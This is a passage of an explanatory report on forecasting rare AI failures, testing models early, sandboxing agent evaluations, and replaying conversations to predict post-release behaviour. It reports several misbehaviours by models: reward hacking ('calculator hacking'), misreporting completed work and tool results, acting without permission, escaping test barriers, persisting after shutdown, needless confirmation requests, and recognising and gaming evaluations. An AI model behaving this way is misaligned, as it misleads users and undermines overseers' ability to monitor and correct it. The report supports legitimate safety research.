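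These deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and small enough that a developer could have tested the whole set. The researchers chose this range so they could check the forecasts. They expected the method to also work for billions of prompts, but had not tested it at that scale.

### Making rare answers more common, then correcting for it

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for every prompt, but Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence instead. In 2026, several groups published ways to measure how often a model gives any harmful answer using less compute.

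Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered model, and gave each harmful answer a weight to correct for the change:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of them is a thousand times less likely in the original. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will then be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. If we sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, we would find no harmful ones 95% of the time. In their experiments, Angell and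 colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They then used the estimates to predict the worst prompt in a larger set, as Jones and colleagues had done, and the predictions were reliable. However, they had rewritten 309 requests 25 times each and split the results at random between the test and the simulated deployment. Most requests therefore had versions in both, which makes prediction easier than it would be with new users.

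Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, address the common situation in which a developer has fine-tuned a model to make a failure rarer and wants to know how rare it has become. In their main example, the model should write a comparison of two secret codes that always takes the same time, because variations in timing can reveal the secret. It fails if it writes an ordinary comparison. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failures before or after the fine-tuning, so they could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped.

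*Amplify.* The researchers reverse the effect of the fine-tuning and then go further in the same direction. For each possible next token $u$, they combine the probabilities from the two versions of the model:

$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_{\text{before}}(u) + \alpha\left[\log p_{\text{before}}(u) - \log p_{\text{after}}(u)\right] - \log Z$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and setting it to 0 gives the original. Higher values should make the failure more common.

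The *locate* step finds a value of $\alpha$ at which failures are common enough to count, but not so common that the failure rate levels off near 100%. Researchers sample answers at a range of values and measure how far the model has moved from the original, without anyone having to judge the answers. In the example, the procedure selected $\alpha = 4.5$.

*Estimate.* At that value, 124 of 1,024 answers were failures, or 12%. For each of the 124, the token probabilities show how its likelihood would respond to a small change in $\alpha$. The average response is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, and the researchers extend a line with that slope back to the real models. If the slope were 1.5, for instance, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be

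$$0.12 \times e^{-1.5 \times 5.5} \approx \text{1 in 32,000}$$

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates to direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The lowest failure rates were about 1 in 100,000, which can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to measure directly. ALE used about 1,000 judged answers per case, plus an average of roughly 2,300 unjudged answers.

They also applied importance sampling to the amplified models. It was slightly more accurate than ALE when failures took a single form, but much worse on some longer programs that could fail in several ways. In one case, the amplified model produced none of the real model's forms of failure, and importance sampling estimated about an eightieth of the true rate. ALE's estimate in that case was within a factor of 1.3 of the true rate, but it also made large errors in other cases, including one estimate that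 was an eighth of the true rate and another that was five times too high. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### When a few prompts cause most failures

Importance sampling can also select prompts instead of answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school maths problems whose names and numbers could be varied to give about 100,000 versions of each. Failures were concentrated in certain versions. In one problem about juggling balls, gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

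Their method tries some versions, records which values lead to errors, and samples those values more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it corrects for the uneven sampling with weights like those above. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer attempts to get equally precise results. In most other cases, it needed about 1.5 to 15 times fewer, and it barely reduced the number of attempts when errors were spread evenly.

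"Five nines" means a model is right 99.999% of the time, a failure rate of 0.001%. Most of the failure rates that the researchers could measure precisely were higher, at around 0.01% to 0.1%. Even so, they found differences that ordinary benchmarks would hide. On one problem, three models all scored above 99.9%, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b. All the results with large savings used a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which removes occasional slips and leaves the errors a model makes consistently.

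### Other estimators and the access they need

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) divides a rare event into stages that are each more likely than the event itself. The method starts from typical internal activations and repeatedly keeps those that come closest to producing a chosen token. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of the whole event, much as multiplying the chances of passing each milestone gives the probability of completing a long task. The paper applies the method to small models with one to four layers, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

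*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses its internal representations to judge which partly written answers are most likely to end in the failure. It then concentrates sampling on continuations of those answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts related techniques from statistical physics.

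| Work | What it estimates | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The worst prompt in a larger set | Sampled answers, though token probabilities make it much cheaper |
| Kim and colleagues | The failure rate over many versions of a problem | Sampled answers and a way to check them |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | The failure rate before and after fine-tuning | All token probabilities from both versions |
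| Angell and colleagues | How often one prompt gets a harmful answer | The model's weights |
| Parulekar and Liu | How often a chosen token is the most likely one | Internal activations |
| Liu and colleagues | How often a rare failure occurs | Internal representations |

An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to an online service and read the answers is therefore limited to the methods in the first two rows. Developers can use all six methods on their own models, and anyone with enough computing power can use all six on models with published weights.

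### Is it worse to guess too high or too low?

Testers need a way to compare estimators on cases where they know the true failure rate. The usual measures work poorly when the estimate is zero, which importance sampling returns when it finds no failures. Measures based on ratios or logarithms become infinite, while ordinary squared error gives an estimate of zero an almost perfect score for any very rare event.

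Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets testers choose how much worse an underestimate is. For a true rate $q$ and an estimate $\hat{q}$, it is

$$B(q, \hat{q}) = \int_q^{\hat{q}} (t-q)(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a very small number that prevents the infinity. This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the one in ALE. At 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low get about the same penalty. At 2, the low estimate gets nearly five times the penalty of the high one. The rule is "proper", meaning that an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting its honest best guess.

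Which method did better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. With roughly equal penalties, Parulekar and Liu's own estimator beat the strongest earlier one on two of their three models and did about equally well on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. Someone deciding whether to release a model that might help with a catastrophe may reasonably prefer the earlier method, while someone with few investigators might not want the false alarms.

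### When the forecasts fail

The most direct challenge to the original method comes from real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used messages labeled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

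Jones and colleagues had underestimated the risk only about a third of the time. The difference may be partly because their prompts all came from one model following the same kind of instruction, while prompts from thousands of people vary much more.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise from having only ten points, which tends to make the forecast too high. The second is curvature, since the forecast may be too high or too low if the true tail bends away from the line. The third arises when the test contains no examples of a rare and dangerous kind of prompt, which always lowers the forecast.

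*The dangerous kind of prompt is missing.* Suppose one prompt in 10,000 in the made-up example uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 999 prompts would miss the trick 90% of the time, and its line would look the same as before. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would include about ten uses of the trick and about five failures, but the line would predict only 0.6. If common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, a better way of drawing the line won't help.

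Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When the researchers left out a safeguard against this, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from 11% to over 50%.

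*Real prompts differ from test prompts.* Jones and colleagues assumed that both came from the same source. In the password game, the forecast's squared error more than quadrupled when they tested only the mildest kind of attack and then deployed against the others. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest using prompts from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real prompts arrive. Replaying old conversations with a new model also helps because the prompts are real, but people may start using a more capable model for things they never tried with the old one.

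Real attackers can keep revising prompts that nearly worked, but the misuse forecasts describe attackers who never learn from a refusal. In one of Angell and colleagues' examples, Phi-4 had an estimated 1 in 200 billion chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. The most effective of 25 ordinary rewrites raised this to about 1 in 670. An attacker could find that wording in minutes, but a forecast based on random prompts might imply that it would appear only after a very large number of conversations.

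*The behaviour occurs only in a situation that the test lacks.* Most of these experiments used a single prompt and a single answer. An agent may misbehave only after several hours of work, when it discovers a password or an account that another agent left behind. If no test includes such a discovery, the measured elicitation probabilities can't be used to predict what the agent would do after one. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to longer conversations by simulating the user's replies, but the estimates would then depend on how realistic the simulated user was. For an agent with internet access, testers would also have to simulate the websites, the other agents and the people it might contact.

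## How early in a model's development can it be tested?

A developer can start testing a model for dangerous abilities at the first checkpoint that follows instructions, well before anyone outside the company has access. A dangerous ability found this early is a clear warning, but a reassuring result may soon be out of date.

### Risks that exist before release

In January 2025, METR called for testing models before wide internal use because a model can be dangerous before its release. METR worried about theft and misuse by staff, and about agents that might sabotage further AI research or copy their own weights to outside computers, possibly during training. It compared AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

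METR also wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. It still considered testing before public release crucial, but not sufficient.

How early developers need to test a model depends on the risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body whose members develop AI, says that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only when access is wide, so developers can test for it closer to release. Tests should come earlier if a model might act autonomously, deceive its testers or be especially dangerous if a sophisticated thief stole it. They should also come earlier if the model is much more capable than the previous one.

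OpenAI later took a similar position in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company had put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it studied the behaviour of models from smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Evidence from smaller runs is available before the larger model exists, which is about as early as possible, but it helps only if the larger model behaves like the smaller ones.

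### What a checkpoint can show

Early in training, a model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions, so a low benchmark score may say little about what it knows. Developers can instead measure its perplexity, which shows how well it predicts a given text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to the $i$-th token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If perplexity on biology papers falls much faster than it did for the previous model, the new model may be learning more biology, but this does not show whether it could help a novice in a laboratory.

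Once a checkpoint can follow instructions, testers can give it benchmarks and simple agent tasks. Some developers award partial credit on hard tasks so they can see progress before the model completes one. The Frontier Model Forum calls such measurements leading indicators. If scores jump in a risky area, the developer may investigate at once or tighten security for the rest of training. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

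Testing a late checkpoint instead of the final model would give testers more time. Some developers are exploring this, using automated measurements to check that the model changes little after the checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that these techniques were not yet reliable and that developers therefore make cautious assumptions about how much a model's capabilities might still change.

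In the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), a former OpenAI employee objected to releasing a model that differs from the one the company tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to the models it launched. An outsider would need access to both versions to check this.

### Why a good result goes out of date

Even without further training, a model can gain an ability that it lacked in a test. Frontier Model Forum points out that a model might fail a test with the tools available today and pass the same test with tools released later.

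More computing time can have a similar effect, whether the model reasons for longer or a user lets it try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a tester who makes ten attempts will probably see only failures, while an attacker who makes 300, and can tell when one has worked, will probably succeed.

People also find new prompting methods that elicit more of a model's abilities, often soon after its release, when many more of them start experimenting. They can also combine models, using one that is good at generating ideas and another that is good at carrying them out. Testers who examine each model alone may miss what the two can do together.

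Developers can allow for these changes by leaving a margin between a model's score and the score considered dangerous. In a made-up example, experts decide that a score of 60% on a hacking test would be dangerous, and a checkpoint scores 45%. If further training adds eight percentage points, new tools add six and better prompting adds five, the score will reach 64%, so the 15-point margin was too small. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for better techniques, treating a result as valid for a limited time, or both. Earlier tests need larger margins because more will change before the next test.

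If a model's weights are published, the safety margin has to cover every later improvement in tools and techniques, because the developer cannot withdraw the copies. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, who said the standard was high partly because the release would be permanent.

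A result showing that a model does have a dangerous ability lasts longer, because new tools won't take the ability away.

### Quick tests first, slow tests where needed

Developers can't run every test on every checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment and how long each took with 2025 methods.

| Assessment | What testers do | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
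| Relative capability | Compare benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe enough | Days | Scores are only indirectly connected to real harm |
| Bottleneck | Test for a skill that experts think attackers lack | A few days to two weeks or so, and longer if the findings are worrying | Experts may have chosen the wrong skill |
| Threat simulation | Act out large parts of an attack with harmless substitutes, often with and without AI help | Longer, with many people involved | Too expensive to repeat for every model |

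A model that is clearly weaker than one already judged safe may need only a quick comparison. If the new model is stronger, testers look for skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, such as the practical laboratory skills a novice lacks. If they find no remaining obstacle, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a simulation.

Using quick tests to decide which models get slower ones saves effort, but it may miss a dangerous ability that the quick tests don't measure. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that gains a new ability, such as using a computer, while scoring lower on traditional benchmarks. It advises asking experts whether the new ability changes the risk, and says developers may prefer to send too many models for further testing than too few.

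The slowest tests can take longer than the interval between models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. From June to August 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet.

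Roughly four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. So few people finished that this comparison could have detected only a very large effect. When the researchers pooled the results of the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely).

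The results came out in February 2026. GPT-5 had come out while the trial was still running, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had followed in November. The trial is still useful evidence about mid-2025 models, but it came too late to inform the release of the three newer ones. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running such studies periodically, outside release schedules, and using them to calibrate quicker tests. For instance, if novices succeed in the laboratory only with models above a certain benchmark score, developers can watch for models that reach that score. The calibration may go out of date as people learn to use the models better.

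### How tests changed the plans for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is the highest level in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

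The company based its judgement on evaluations from the previous few days and on expert opinion, but published no scores. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later, many training and evaluation jobs were still paused.

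Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI had already postponed GPT-5.6 for several weeks after the US government raised possible cybersecurity risks.

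The finding came four weeks before Astra's release, which is early by the usual standard but harder to judge by METR's. OpenAI had internal work to pause, so Astra was already running inside the company, but the announcement did not include how many employees were using it or for what.

On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the Critical threshold and described some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the second test, during which it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

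In expert-led assessments, Astra also built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't exactly match the definition. The first route to the threshold requires attacks on "many" critical systems without human intervention, while the expert examples involve one browser and one operating system, neither of which OpenAI named. The announcement also omitted how many attempts the experts made and how much they guided the model. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card, the safety document published with the model. A company deciding whether to tighten security doesn't need to settle these points first, because waiting for proof could lead to a stolen model or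 a real attack.

The evidence about how Astra tends to behave was weaker. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very difficult hacking tasks and placed a tempting target in the security systems around them. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the target in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Transformer called the evidence for Astra's good behaviour questionable, partly because the model is so aware of being evaluated. That objection applies less to the cyber capability results, because a model can't fake a working attack.

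OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient and began releasing Astra on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

### The model that OpenAI held back

Tests of behaviour led OpenAI to shelve the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had done. Mint adds that it sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

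One improvement in the new version was that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this kind of persistence and staying within authorised limits. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks might have shown only the improvement.

The press accounts, which rely largely on Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, give no failure rates. They also omit how the testers defined deception and how far the model fell below the company's standard. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the problem appeared in one run in ten or one in 10,000, or whether another developer would have released the same model.

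Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model and train it further. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, the previous public version. Results on most alignment tests were similar, but GPT-6.2 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

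GPT-6.1 had fallen short on honest reporting, among other areas. GPT-6.2 may be much better at it than GPT-6.1 and still somewhat worse than GPT-6, but nobody outside the company can check this without figures for GPT-6.1. Even the similar scores are harder to interpret, because the newer model has higher evaluation awareness and may have recognised more of the tests.

### How much time outside testers get

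OpenAI promised on Friday 7 August that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. There were 18 working days between that announcement and the start of the release, so even an evaluator who began the following Monday would have had fewer than the 20 working days that the field's voluntary standard often calls for.

Complaints about short tests predate Astra. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were not discovered until two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

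Automation can speed up benchmarks, which computers can run in parallel. It helps less with work that depends on people, such as inventing new ways to misuse a model or judging whether its laboratory advice would work. The estimated few days to two weeks for a bottleneck assessment begin when testers receive the model. By then, the developer's team may have spent months with earlier checkpoints, while outsiders may be seeing the model for the first time.

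The Frontier Model Forum mentions that a developer can also give testers more time by installing safeguards strong enough for the worst plausible result, then finishing the slower tests during a limited release. This works only if the safeguards are effective and the developer is willing to withdraw the model if the results are bad.

Which version of a model evaluators receive matters as much as when they receive it. Bowen and colleagues wanted government institutes to test models before developers add safeguards. They had no such access, so they used harmless-looking chemistry questions to estimate what four models knew, then turned the questions into openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% of the harmless-looking questions correctly. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. An evaluator who saw only the refusals might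 have concluded that o1 knew less than GPT-4o.

### When testing causes harm

More time and fuller access would improve early tests, but they also increase what can go wrong. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) explains why agents are harder to test safely than ordinary software. When an ordinary program fails a test, it normally does nothing more until a programmer changes it. An agent that fails can make a new plan, look for another tool, write its own code or pass part of the work to a second agent. Testers encourage this by giving it a goal without prescribing a method. If the intended method doesn't work, the agent may find a connection to the real internet useful.

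Testers may also turn off safeguards, so a model may run with fewer restrictions than it will have after release, before anyone understands its abilities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and those that targeted real people in AISI's exercise were all being tested at the time.

Lu's solution is to put one barrier inside another. Testers can relax safeguards within the inner barrier, but never those on the outer one. If an agent escapes the inner barrier, they can let it continue for a while to see, for example, whether it recruits another agent. They must stop the test if it could affect real people or systems, if it exceeds agreed limits, or if they can no longer monitor it properly. The outer controls can be fairly simple, because blocking a network connection doesn't require understanding why the agent attempted it.

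Stopping an agent can be complicated because it may have scheduled tasks or started programs that continue without it. One of those programs could be set to act when the agent stops sending a regular signal. Testers need a record of everything the agent started so that they can disable such a program before shutting the agent down. Even then, they may be unable to undo changes the agent has made to another organisation's computers. Lu proposes these measures but does not report testing them.

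The outer barrier makes a test less realistic. Deployed agents deal with live websites, real accounts and strangers who answer their messages, and testers have to imitate all of these. A capable model may detect the difference and change its behavior. Biological tests have a similar limit. Researchers can't safely or legally ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they use harmless substitutes.

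AISI gave its agents access to the live internet and learned how they treated a real software maintainer, who had not agreed to take part. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has since resumed training its most capable systems, but only after cutting off their internet access. That makes an escape during training less likely, but observing the models in training will also reveal less about what they do online.

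## How well can behaviour after release be predicted beforehand?

A developer replacing a chatbot with a new version has records of what people asked the old one, and many users will ask the new one for similar things. Deployment simulation uses these records to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. OpenAI has checked forecasts for several of its models against what happened after release. Most of the forecasts were fairly close, but a few were badly wrong.

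### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI run the simulation in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies, with an automated audit, for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
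4. Add any such kinds to the list, fix the graders' instructions, and count. If a grader marks 20 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the forecast prevalence of hateful replies is 0.02%.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

A developer can cover more situations by replaying more conversations. The simulation stops after one reply, so it doesn't include the user's reaction. In preliminary experiments, continuing the simulation for several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

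The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as a model claiming to have finished work it had not done.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. These came too late to inform the release, but the researchers made them a day before first looking at the outcomes.

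### Did the forecasts beat simpler ones?

OpenAI already used what it calls challenging prompts to anticipate changes in behaviour. These are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. If a new model fails on more of them than the old one did, the company expects more failures in use.

Challenging prompts exist for nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes that large.

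Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model had failed on any of the prompts about extremist content, so they yielded no prediction. When the real change was by a factor of less than 1.5, the challenging prompts were right in nine of 14 cases and the simulation in eight.

Before a release, a developer knows how large a change the simulation forecasts, but not which changes will turn out to be large. Based on the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in ten of those 12.

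Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because fabricated facts are far more common than extremist content whichever model is used. Comparing the forecasts with one that simply repeats the previous model's rate is a stricter test.

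The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
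| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in false claims about tools, which assuming no change would have missed. For the last three behaviours, the old rate was closer to the actual rate than the simulation's prediction was.

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. The researchers had chosen the score in advance. For a forecast $p$, and $K$ bad replies out of $N$, it is

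$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score means the outcome was less surprising given the forecast. Errors on common behaviours count for more, so missing a rate by a factor of two adds about a hundred times as much to the score if the behaviour is a hundred times as common. A few categories therefore decided the result. The simulation's gain on false claims about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and its loss on calculator hacking left it with the worse score overall.

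Carroll and colleagues found two errors after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the corrected results as confirmation. They had entered the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was, although even with that mistake its advantage over assuming no change was not statistically significant. The other error made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. After both corrections, the simulation's rates were still better than those from challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The simulation's original forecasts from 6 March, the only ones made before the release, had shown no significant advantage over either alternative.

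The simulation was more useful when rates had changed substantially. Its forecasts were more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate, though it may be an artefact of the simulation. OpenAI acknowledges that even occasional large errors make it hard for a developer to tell a real change from an artefact.

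### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, in which a model collects rewards in training without doing what the developer wanted. Jayjader, a commenter on a discussion site, quotes a passage that appears to come from an earlier OpenAI post. According to the passage, the behaviour came from a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

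This was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Carroll and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the period. Their automated audit, run in retrospect on GPT-5.1's replies to old GPT-5 conversations, would have found it before release. The behaviour was new with GPT-5.1, so replaying old conversations can reveal faults that the originals do not contain. But it was also the most frequent misaligned behaviour in any of the forecasts, so the audit might still miss something rarer or better hidden. The researchers call the result limited evidence.

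The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in about 0.003% or more of conversations, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times on average in a sample that size, and at least ten times in 99.5% of such samples. The audit therefore shows that GPT-5.4 had no new misalignment this common, if it never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The researchers assumed this, and their only supporting case is calculator hacking.

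Finding a behaviour did not mean they could forecast it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation put calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers took a third measurement, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in its own real conversations. If $r_{\text{self}}$ is the rate of misbehaviour in those replies, the error splits into two parts:

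$$\frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{actual}}} = \frac{r_{\text{forecast}}}{r_{\text{self}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{self}}}{r_{\text{actual}}}$$

The first fraction differs from 1 when people talk to the new model differently than they did to the old one, and the second when the simulated environment differs from the real service. These errors can cancel. If the first fraction is 2 and the second is 0.5, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

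Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. With a perfect copy of the real service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that differed from what ChatGPT uses to run its models, and they say they have since fixed this. Engineers can work on that kind of error, but they can't control what people will ask. Forecasts for a later ChatGPT model would show how much the fix helped.

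Predictions also depend on which conversations are sampled. The team sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but rates of misbehaviour vary over time even while the same model is in service. Later analysis suggested that sampling only the most recent conversations would have given better predictions.

### Can a model tell a replay from a test?

In the same study, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as evaluations, depending on the group of tests, and 5.38% of real conversations. OpenAI reports that the model labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations.

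The model's reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often asking for help with schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

A model may be able to recognise a test when asked without otherwise thinking about it, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before its replies. GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model's behaviour when the task doesn't mention this. Metagaming occurred in up to 76% of runs in the alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. Replays were within a factor of 2.6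 of real use on all three measures.

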